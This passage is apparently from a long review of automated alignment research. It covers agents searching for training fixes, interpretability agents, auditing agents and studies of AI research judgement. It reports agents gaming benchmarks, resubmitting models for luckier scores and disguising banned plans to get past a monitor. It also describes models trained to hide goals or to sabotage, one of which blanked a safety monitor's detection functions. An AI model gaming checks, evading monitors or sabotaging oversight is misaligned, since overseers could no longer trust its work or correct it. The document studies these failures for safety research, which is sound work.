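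The agents found other shortcuts on two further tasks, judging solutions to mathematics problems and to coding problems. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. In coding, they wrote tests and ran the solutions, and so got the labels without using the teacher or the student. The researchers had not predicted any of these shortcuts, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers therefore used only the chat task for the search, and kept mathematics and coding to check whether the finished methods worked on other tasks.

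For that check, Wen and colleagues took two methods from the chat task and allowed changes only to their settings. The best method worked on both mathematics and coding. The other, which relied on the strong model's own first guesses, worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where those guesses were much worse.

Wen and colleagues also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. The model's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they measured those preferences badly, because they only asked the model for a one-letter choice. They made a single attempt, using a method that had recovered 78% of the gap rather than the one that reached 97%, so this is weak evidence that the agents' methods fail at scale, though there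 is no evidence yet that any of them works there.

### Ten failures and a harder score to cheat

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), replaced the single open problem with ten known ways in which models misbehave. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce each one. The experiments used small open models that showed the failure clearly and had room to improve.

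The score again measures how much of a gap a method closes, but here the gap runs from the untrained model's score to a perfect score. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score is the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers) of the fractions closed on each. This makes it hard to win by exploiting one benchmark. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%, and a method that made no progress on one of them would score zero.

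The percentages below come from the paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Each failure had its own benchmarks, so a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a better fix.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
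| Deception | Says under pressure what it otherwise treats as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in the text it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
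| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

A run began with four agents surveying the literature. Five researcher agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, a researcher read the survey and the scores so far, ranked a few possible methods, and wrote a short paper describing its choice before it had any results. A monitoring agent read the code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The researcher then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, sent it to a separate evaluator, and shared the score with the others. Agents submitted a trained model instead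 of a list of predictions, so they could not extract the answers one at a time as they had in April.

The agents' designs mostly improved on published ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on the work of Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The agents also closed the smallest share of the gap on sycophancy.

Their best method for deception addresses a problem like the one Wei and colleagues had with their false sums, where a model could get full marks by disagreeing with everything. The agent built pairs of training examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to affirm the true statement and correct the false one, so it could not succeed by contradicting whatever the user wrote. The best human proposal for the same failure also included examples to prevent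 this. The core idea of both was to train the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

Agents still cheated in this study, but less successfully. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 research records. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, and one agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported as their best came from these attempts. However, the count includes only the attempts the monitor noticed, and these agents often stated their intentions openly in their reasoning.

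### Held-out tests and larger models

Each failure also had a benchmark that the agents never saw. The one for sycophancy used conversations in which the user keeps pushing a false assumption. On all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held. In tests using Petri, a tool in which one AI model talks to another to provoke bad behaviour, the methods also did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.

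These results are much stronger than a high score on the benchmarks the agents were working on. They still cover a narrow kind of generalisation, because Chen and colleagues chose unseen benchmarks that tested the same cause of the failure. For example, a model might lie because someone pressures it or because someone instructs it to, and a fix for the first may not help with the second.

The agents' later gains may also matter less than their scores suggest. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer. A method near the middle of the agents' ranking brought this down to 5.4, and the winning method only to 5.7. The difference between the two methods is well within the margin of error, so moving from the middle of the ranking to the top had no visible effect on the audit. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures,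 and they caution that progress might have continued too slowly for them to detect.

A researcher who gives agents only one benchmark can get a method that scores very well on it but hardly works on others. One team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the single prompt-injection benchmark it worked on. On two related benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model slightly worse on one of them. Three teams that each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark had similar trouble.

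Chen and colleagues rejected a fix if it clearly damaged the model's college-level knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. But the tests were small, so a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to be detected. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported fixes, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A developer would probably not accept such a loss in a product without a good reason.

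Chen and colleagues made their claims more cautious in the current version of the paper. They removed "reliably" from the title and limited its claim to "well-characterized" failures, which in this study means failures that existing tests can measure. In the abstract, they now describe the human researchers' methods as "one-shot" and say that the agents' methods "largely" preserved general ability. They previously wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked, but now say that this is decided by benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance. The new wording is more accurate, since people chose the benchmarks and AI judges graded some of the answers.

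In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model, using only about 2,400 examples. This suggests that a weaker model can help align a stronger one. However, Sonnet could see the audit scores and try again more than 50 times, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Anthropic's full training has to deal with many other kinds of behaviour, so these scores don't mean that 2,400 examples could replace it.

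### Are the human comparisons fair?

In April, two people tuned four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If both people worked eight hours a day for seven days, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. The agents also started with the code for the human-tuned methods. The result shows that a large search can beat a week of tuning known methods, but not that the agents were better researchers than the two people.

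The August study had a larger human group, but gave its members fewer chances. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to search for papers and write up the proposal. Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored the ideas. None of the researchers could see a score and try again. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure. At 30 minutes per method, they used about 75 hours of training per failure, compared with about an hour and a half for a human idea that Chen and colleagues trained three times.

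The extra attempts raise the best score in two ways. An agent can learn from each failure, and the best of many noisy scores will be too high. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points above the method's true value on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

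Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* makes the difference between agents and humans on deception look especially large by comparing the agents' best methods with average human ideas. The agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human ideas closed 20% on average. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that proposal closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap.

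The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. If they spread 150 methods evenly over 48 hours, they would have tried about 20 by then, so their first ideas may have been no better than the human ones. A fairer test would compare the agents' first proposals with the researchers', then give both groups the same number of attempts and the same computing power.

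The comparison is more useful as a guide to cost. Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for eight hours' work on an idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding training, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. For roughly the price of one human proposal, plus computing, a research group could try 150 methods. The human researchers couldn't have tried that many in the same time, even if the rules had allowed it.

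### Starting from human ideas

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they start from a researcher's idea. They gave one human idea to each of 30 new runs and let 30 others choose their own direction. Both groups scored similarly. On jailbreaks, they also gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. This made the early attempts more varied, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods as the agents converged on the same family of solutions.

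Human ideas may still be useful to the agents, because every run began with a survey of published research, nearly all of which presumably came from people. The experiment shows only that one more idea, from a researcher with a day to think about it, added little to that. It also tested only ideas for reaching a fixed target, so a researcher who thought the target was wrong had no way to say so.

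The result seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting directions clearly helped. The August agents used a newer model, had a literature survey, and worked on problems with well-known remedies. Any of these differences could explain why they needed less direction, but neither study tested them separately.

### What people still supplied

| | Weak-to-strong study, April | Ten failures, August |
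|---|---|---|
| Problem | Whether a weak model can train a stronger one | Which ten failures to reduce, and in which models |
| Measure | Performance gap recovered on chat preferences | Three to five benchmarks per failure, with limits on lost ability |
| Held-out tests | Mathematics, coding and a production trial | An unseen benchmark, Petri audits and larger models |
| Reading of the result | Which gains were shortcuts, and why the production trial failed | Whether the comparison with people was fair, and how broad a claim to make |

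Before accepting a benchmark in August, people read about 25 of its questions and 25 model answers to check that the labels were right and that the questions provoked the intended behaviour. They also had to guess how a method might raise the score without making the model safer. In a separate week-long run on a larger model, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. Their highest-scoring attempt got 48 on a combined scale, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to reject any attempt that did this, and the best attempt that passed scored under 22.

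The results may become harder to interpret as the agents do more. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs at the research organisation Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often misunderstood what had happened. The agents also often misunderstood the purpose of the number they were trying to raise. The methods in the Anthropic studies were still fairly easy to follow, and Wen and colleagues spent much less time understanding them than inventing them would have taken.

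For many alignment questions, nobody knows how to define a good score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automating work on these questions could convince people that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is trying to mislead them. Chen and colleagues cite this argument and say that their own results may not carry over to open-ended research.

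People chose the models, the measures and the test sets. Anthropic's agents then "designed the experiments" by choosing the training data, the training method and which comparison to run next. These choices are still a large part of a researcher's job, and the agents made them well. But a fixed score gives agents no reason to avoid harms it doesn't measure, such as the stubbornness that training against sycophancy can cause.

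## Interpreting results, and agents that investigate other models

Interpreting results is difficult partly because the same data often fit more than one claim about why something happened. Suppose the agent running the sycophancy experiment returns this table, with invented numbers:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly when the user gives no opinion | 90% | 90% |
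| Sides with a mistaken user | 60% | 20% |

The model may now give less weight to what users believe. Or it may have learned to recognise the training format, in which an invented professor introduces himself and states an opinion, and would still give in to a user who objected in some other way. To find out which, the researcher could drop the professor and have the user object after the model has answered. The model should side with the user about 20% of the time if the first explanation is right, and about 60% if the second is. An agent could run this test quickly, but only after somebody has thought of the second explanation.

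### Two rejected papers

The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* did all the engineering for two projects, but had much more trouble working out what their results meant. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central question from each of two unpublished papers, gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot look up the answer because the paper is unpublished, and the reviewers have spent months on the question.

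One question was whether a language model's personas (its stable patterns of behaviour) can be measured and controlled by changing its weights. The other was how to detect, without correct answers to compare against, that a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the data changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the AI model, and separate computing power for experiments. On a six-point scale, the authors gave the personas paper 2 and the detector paper 1, both clear rejections. Their reasons can be sorted by function:

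| Function | Why the authors rejected the papers |
|---|---|
| Problem selection | The personas paper did not establish what changing weights achieves that existing methods can't |
| Literature work | The recommended detector was nearly the same as published ones |
| Experiment design | The personas agent seemed to have picked five traits by hand. It trained models on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words. The other agent tested its detector mostly on artificial changes to the data |
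| Coding | The agent wrote its own version of a rival method whose code was public |
| Interpretation | After a few failed attempts, the agent concluded that no detector of a whole class could work |

Both authors also found the papers very hard to read. They had no complaints about the execution, and they praised the agents' literature searches and first hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas.

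The detector agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then argued that signals from inside the model could not help, though its data supported only a narrower negative result. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, agreed from his own experience that the signals it had tried don't work, but called the generalization "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

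The agent's own AI reviewer had also objected that six failed statistics don't rule out a seventh. In general, the AI reviews found many of the faults that the authors later found, but listed them beside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The agents' self-review never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. That might mean an AI reviewer can recognise bad research, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one.

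The agents were much better at checking whether their numbers were right. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Subagents, which did parts of the work for the main agent, invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the problem each time. When a new result seemed to overturn the detector paper's conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Someone who audited only the code and the numbers would have thought fairly well of this work.

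Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions themselves. The agents were also required to submit a paper, which may have pushed them toward presenting failure as a finding. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They released the reviews and most of the records so that others can disagree. A second run of the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, had nearly all the same faults, although that agent found and used real data that had changed over time.

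### Agents that explain parts of a model

Interpretability agents look for an explanation inside a model. In the sycophancy project, such an agent might work like this:

1. It forms a hypothesis about one component, for example that it carries the user's opinion to the place where the model writes its answer.
2. It builds inputs to test the hypothesis, such as the same false sum with a user who believes it, a user who doubts it, and no opinion at all.
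3. It reads the component's activations, which are the numbers the component produces for each input.
4. It revises the hypothesis. If the component is just as active when the opinion comes from a newspaper, the first version was too narrow.
5. After several rounds, it writes an explanation and lists the evidence.

Early results were discouraging. *FIND* (2023) asked language models to describe functions whose structure was already known, so that the descriptions could be checked. It concluded that methods relying on the language models of the time were unlikely to automate even high-level interpretability tasks robustly.

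MAIA, from 2024, applied the full loop to vision models, using an early version of GPT-4 that could read images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor, built on newer models, that could write its experiments as free-form code and reuse earlier results. Researchers still use MAIA, and *AnyBottle* (2026) prints the instructions for a compact version. This version starts from the real images that most activate a component, then generates or edits images and measures how strongly the component responds to each. For example, the agent might suspect that a component detects dogs, then find that it responds just as strongly to a picture edited to show the lawn without the dog. The agent is instructed to request one to three images or edits at a time, and the program tells it to conclude after 25 rounds.

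In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it circuits from language models. A circuit is a set of components that together perform one task. In the best-known task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". Most of the components were attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's.

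The agent could see which words a head attended to and the model's leading prediction for the next word at each stage. It could also use activation patching, which copies a component's output from one input into the model's run on another. If the model's answer changes, the component has a causal effect on it. In each round the agent read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses, and chose new experiments. For the drink example, it replaced giving with talking, and then replaced the people with a company and a client, to see whether the head responded to the meaning or to the grammar. It used about 14 tool calls per component. A final step grouped components that seemed to do the same job.

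### Why an explanation can score well and be wrong

No one has a verified explanation of a real model's internals to check against, so Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's explanations with those published in six studies by human researchers. Another model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's explanations to a human explanation of the same circuit. The agent appeared competitive with the researchers, though it seldom agreed with them completely. It did about as well as a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and explained them in one pass. Haklay and colleagues then found several problems with the comparison.

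The human explanation can be wrong or incomplete. One study described a head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. The agent disagreed, so Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, and the previous word got the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent loses marks under the scoring rule for noticing such a problem with the human explanation.

The agent may also have seen the published answer in training. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the Mary and John circuit, it listed the components by number and described what each one does, without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. Claude's prior knowledge would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, rarely used the original paper's terms, and still got some components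 wrong. On another task, Claude guessed much of the published answer from the prompts alone. Each circuit has only two to seven human explanations to match, so a plausible guess has a good chance of scoring.

To test whether the Claude agent used its experimental results, researchers mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into them. The agent's accuracy fell substantially once scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mix, so memory alone can't explain its performance. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent was relying on memory or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

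A third way an explanation can mislead a scorer is by correctly predicting when a component is active while being wrong about what the component causes. Suppose a component is active whenever a user states an opinion, and the agent writes that it "makes the model defer to users". This explanation would score perfectly on a test of whether it helps someone predict when the component is active. But switching the component off might leave the model as sycophantic as before, because the opinion also affects the answer by another route. The tools *AnyBottle* lists for MAIA would not reveal this, because they let the agent learn what activates a component but not how the component affects the model's output. Activation patching can test the causal claim, at least on the inputs the agent tries.

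Haklay and colleagues propose a score that doesn't require a human explanation to compare against. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the human researchers' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The score tests only the groupings, so an agent could group the heads perfectly and still describe every group wrongly.

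Using a language model as the judge adds uncertainty. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) had an agent develop statistical models that other AI agents can interpret easily, and relied on language models for its tests. It acknowledges that the scores may not measure what people find understandable.

### Agents that audit whole models

An auditing agent investigates both a model's behaviour and its internals, usually without knowing what it is looking for. It talks to the target model, notices something odd, forms a hypothesis and designs conversations to test it. In one run from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, output from an interpretability tool suggested that the target recommended bottled water too often. The agent then asked questions that would reveal this habit, and the target's answers confirmed it.

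To measure how well such agents work, researchers train a target to have a known problem and hide what it is from the auditor. Anthropic tested three kinds of agent this way:

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find a hidden goal in a model trained to keep it secret | 13% of runs; 42% when a further process combined many runs |
| Evaluation agent | Build a test for a behaviour that researchers name | 88% of runs produced a test that told models with the behaviour from models without it |
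| Red-teaming agent | Provoke unknown bad behaviour in hundreds of conversations | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

The investigator tended to fixate on its first idea, which is why combining runs helped. If runs were independent, four would have about a 43% chance of including at least one success, but someone would still have to recognise it. Anthropic had also developed and tested the investigator on the same hidden-goal model, so the 13% and 42% may be too high for other models. The red-teaming agent's score depended on people reading many worrying transcripts to find the real problems.

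Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) publicly released the tool that Chen and colleagues later used to test their fixes. The user describes a situation in a short instruction, Petri's agent builds a long conversation from it, and another model scores the result. With 111 such instructions, Petri provoked deception, attempts to undermine oversight and other misbehaviour across 14 leading models. This shows that the tool can find problems, but not how many it misses, because nobody has a full list of the problems in a real model.

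Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models for *AuditBench* from one open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each target had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, making up citations on AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained further not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. Every set let the agent chat with the target, and most added one more tool.

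| Added tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that makes the target write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

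These rates come from lenient scoring. The agent submitted ten predictions per run, and a run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. A successful run could therefore include nine predictions that did not match. Some of those might describe real behaviours, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the oddities that Llama already had. But a developer auditing a new model would get all ten predictions without knowing which were right.

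Some tools introduced false findings. Targets steered toward honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. Petri's summaries helped agents catch a model deferring to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but made them less likely to catch one withholding information to protect animals (37 runs, down from 60). Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of those with summaries also tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, that the other agents hardly ever raised.

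The agents often failed to find the right explanation even when they had good evidence. One target grew peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries directly described this rising enthusiasm, but the agents called it sycophancy. Another target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. An interpretability tool pointed the agents toward the input and output formats of competitive programming, but they responded with general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that coming up with the right hypothesis is hard, though checking one against evidence is easy. The detector agent also failed at coming up with the right hypothesis.

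Success depended greatly on how the researchers had trained the target. Across all tools, agents found 51.3% of the planted behaviours in the easiest group, where the target had learned from documents describing its behaviour and had weaker training against confessing. They found 22.2% in the hardest group, where it had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A stronger investigator than Haiku might narrow this gap. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model that has become misaligned by accident.

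### Deciding what to believe

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested whether a person working with an auditing agent, Petri, could identify saboteurs (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. Petri held about 2,100 conversations with the models. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

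The agent's own reports would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Evidence against the other two almost always appeared in its summaries of individual conversations. In one conversation, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, and it made the monitor's detection functions return nothing. But when the agent averaged its scores and wrote an overall report, hundreds of conversations that showed vaguer misbehaviour obscured the few damning ones. Bowman found the damning ones by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

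Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as the public version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The problem came partly from the unusually erratic models in the test, but it would still matter in practice if a new model were both erratic and hostile.

Bowman had to interpret the conversations as well as read them. One of the harmless models, acting as a monitor, filed a clearly false report, which on its own looks a lot like sabotage. He searched for more examples, found nothing clear, and put the chance that the harmless models were saboteurs below 50%. He put that chance above 97% for each of the real saboteurs and said he would try hard to block a broad release.

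Choosing which findings matter is also a weakness in newer models. *How good are slop-vestigators?* tests how well AI agents investigate an incident and write a report on it without being told what happened. The score mostly measures how many of the important findings the report covers. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 51.5%, but most of its runs switched to the older Opus 4.8 partway through. GPT-6 Astra is a very capable model but scored 38.4%, partly because it was worse at choosing what to include. A commenter on *How good are slop-vestigators?* guesses that agents would do well on narrow true-or-false questions and are already good at collecting evidence once they have the big picture.

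This suggests a division of work in which a person proposes an explanation and an agent looks for evidence for and against it. In the sycophancy project, the researcher would suggest that the model had merely learned to recognise the invented professor, and the agent would write and run conversations that leave him out. An agent can also propose explanations, as long as someone keeps looking for others after finding one that fits.

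People also keep the job of deciding what a finding is evidence for. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs were easier to catch because they made no attempt to hide and some also sabotaged coding work outside Anthropic. The result is good evidence that an audit by a person and an agent would notice a current Claude model that was openly sabotaging the company. It is much weaker evidence about a model that conceals its aims or behaves well when it suspects a test, and whoever combines such findings into a safety verdict has to keep the two claims separate. The audit missed some evidence even from these open saboteurs. When researchers had one of them continue the words "The next time I'm deployed," outside a normal conversation, it wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

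## Choosing which problems to work on

Problem selection includes decisions of very different sizes. A researcher decides what to try next many times a day, which proposal to spend months on a few times a year, and which research programme to spend years on perhaps once or twice in a career. Larger decisions take longer to prove right or wrong, and there is less evidence about how well AI would make them.

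| Decision | Example from the sycophancy project | Time until the result is known | Evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step | Read the smallest model's replies, or train it again with a new seed | Hours or days | 129 moments from real research sessions |
| Proposal | Spend four months on training that leaves updating intact, or on sycophancy in long conversations | Months | 92 comparisons of written proposals |
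| Programme | Spend years on sycophancy, or on interpretability | Years, if ever | Accounts of what companies delegate |

### The next step

Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. Several Claude models each read the session up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The suggestion was judged better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026.

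This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better, and many sensible alternatives would beat a known detour. Anthropic also tested the models on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there their suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose every decision is either a detour or a strong move, and Mythos Preview would win 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second. It would then beat the researcher on more than half of all decisions only if over two thirds of her decisions were detours. If one in ten were, it would beat her on about 24%. It might still equal her on many of the others, since suggesting the same strong move would not count as beating her.

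The judge's hindsight probably raises the score on detours too. The judge has evidence that the researcher's choice was unproductive, but nobody tried the model's suggestion, so its flaws may never have been found. A reasonable choice can also turn out badly. If a crash has two equally likely causes and the researcher checks the wrong one first, the judge will prefer a model that named the other, even if the model was only lucky. The result on strong moves makes it unlikely that the judge prefers anything written by Claude, but doesn't remove the effect of hindsight on detours.

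Both problems affect every model in the test, so the rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone. With 129 moments, each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the improvement is probably real.

A researcher also has to choose among her own ideas for small experiments. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven new papers on language processing. Working alone or as a team of copies, each model proposed five small experiments per paper and ranked them. A separate agent then attempted all of them, and three AI auditors judged the results. The experiment a model ranked first was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the model had written first worked about as well, and the models tended to write the obvious experiments first. Their ranking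 may therefore have added very little.

### Which proposal to pursue

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI can choose between proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for four-month projects, three for each of 45 questions. One proposal was to measure whether a model can attack a monitoring system more easily after seeing records of its own earlier work inside that system. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, discussed it in pairs, then revised their scores.

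Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the reasons for disagreement that came up in the discussions. About 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for judgements the researcher felt strongly confident about.

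To build the test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer on 77% of these. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the chosen answer 60% of the time. The other 18 ranged from 41% to 59%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both very capable at other work, were close to 50%. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would be expected to score nearly 60%. Fable 5 may have done more than guess, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

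Some of the models' mistakes may be easy to fix. Although instructed to judge proposals on their merits, the models tended to prefer whichever best answered the question it was written for. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. The models also strongly preferred proposals they rated as important. The researchers' preferences had little to do with those ratings and were more closely related to how novel the models thought a proposal was.

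A high score on this test would show that a model can predict which proposals experienced researchers prefer after discussing them. Such a model could give a useful first opinion or remove weak proposals before a meeting. It might still be bad at finding proposals that lead to good research, because the scoring doesn't use research results. The filtering removed many pairs on which researchers disagreed, and these probably include most of the hard choices. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. One researcher supplied about 40% of the chosen answers, so a model might also lose marks for not sharing that person's views. Only eight of the 50 proposals in the test scored 4 or 5, so the test mostly measures whether a model can tell weak proposals from ordinary ones.

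A model can also agree with researchers for reasons that have nothing to do with taste. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) showed eight models the results of a recent machine-learning paper and two possible next directions. One was the recommendation of the paper's authors, and the other was a plausible direction from a similar paper. The models consistently chose the authors' direction in 45% to 67.5% of the 80 pairs. A simple rule that picked whichever direction was worded more like the paper would have chosen it in 80%. Trehan and Chopra therefore describe disagreement with the paper's authors as a difference in preference, not an error.

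### Coming up with ideas

People can also misjudge an idea before anyone tries it. In an early study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, more than 100 language processing researchers rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones, without knowing which were which. In a second study, researchers carried out some of the ideas. Kanke writes that the AI ideas then lost their advantage, while *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) says only that it narrowed. The models in those studies are now old, but people can still misjudge newer models' ideas when they rate them on paper.

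Baig and colleagues tried a small version of the blind comparison in alignment research. In December 2025 they entered two AI-written proposals, which they judged the best of 40, in a real meeting to choose projects for Anthropic's fellowship programme. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. Two proposals are too few to say much about AI ideas in general. Baig and colleagues think the result partly reflects how little time reviewers have, as well as the models' ability to write good proposals.

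Zhong and colleagues gave AI agents the literature of four fields, including code generation and automated research, up to the end of 2025. They had the agents write more than 90,000 proposals and compared these with papers published in 2026. Since those papers also differ from one another, they used the overlap among the papers as the human level. The AI proposals' overlap with the papers was about 18% of that level.

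The AI proposals matched the papers more often on the problem and the reason for studying it than on the method. This suggests that AI may find it easier to identify a problem that other people consider worthwhile than to find a promising way to attack it. The matches are weaker evidence that AI can tell which problems deserve attention, because a whole field can neglect an important one. Experts who reviewed a sample without knowing the source gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, so these seem unlikely to have been neglected opportunities. At least four of the six models were small or cheap, so the best current models might do better.

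Kanke's newer models also mostly stayed close to the papers they had read. Kanke asked them for novel research inspired by each paper, but only about 5% of their experiments opened a new direction. Two thirds built on the paper, and a quarter checked one of its claims. On one paper, the four larger models all began with the same experiment, whether they worked alone or as a team. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced two thirds of the experiments that both went beyond the paper and were not obvious. Kanke didn't give human researchers the same task, so nobody knows whether they would have been more original.

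### How much direction agents need

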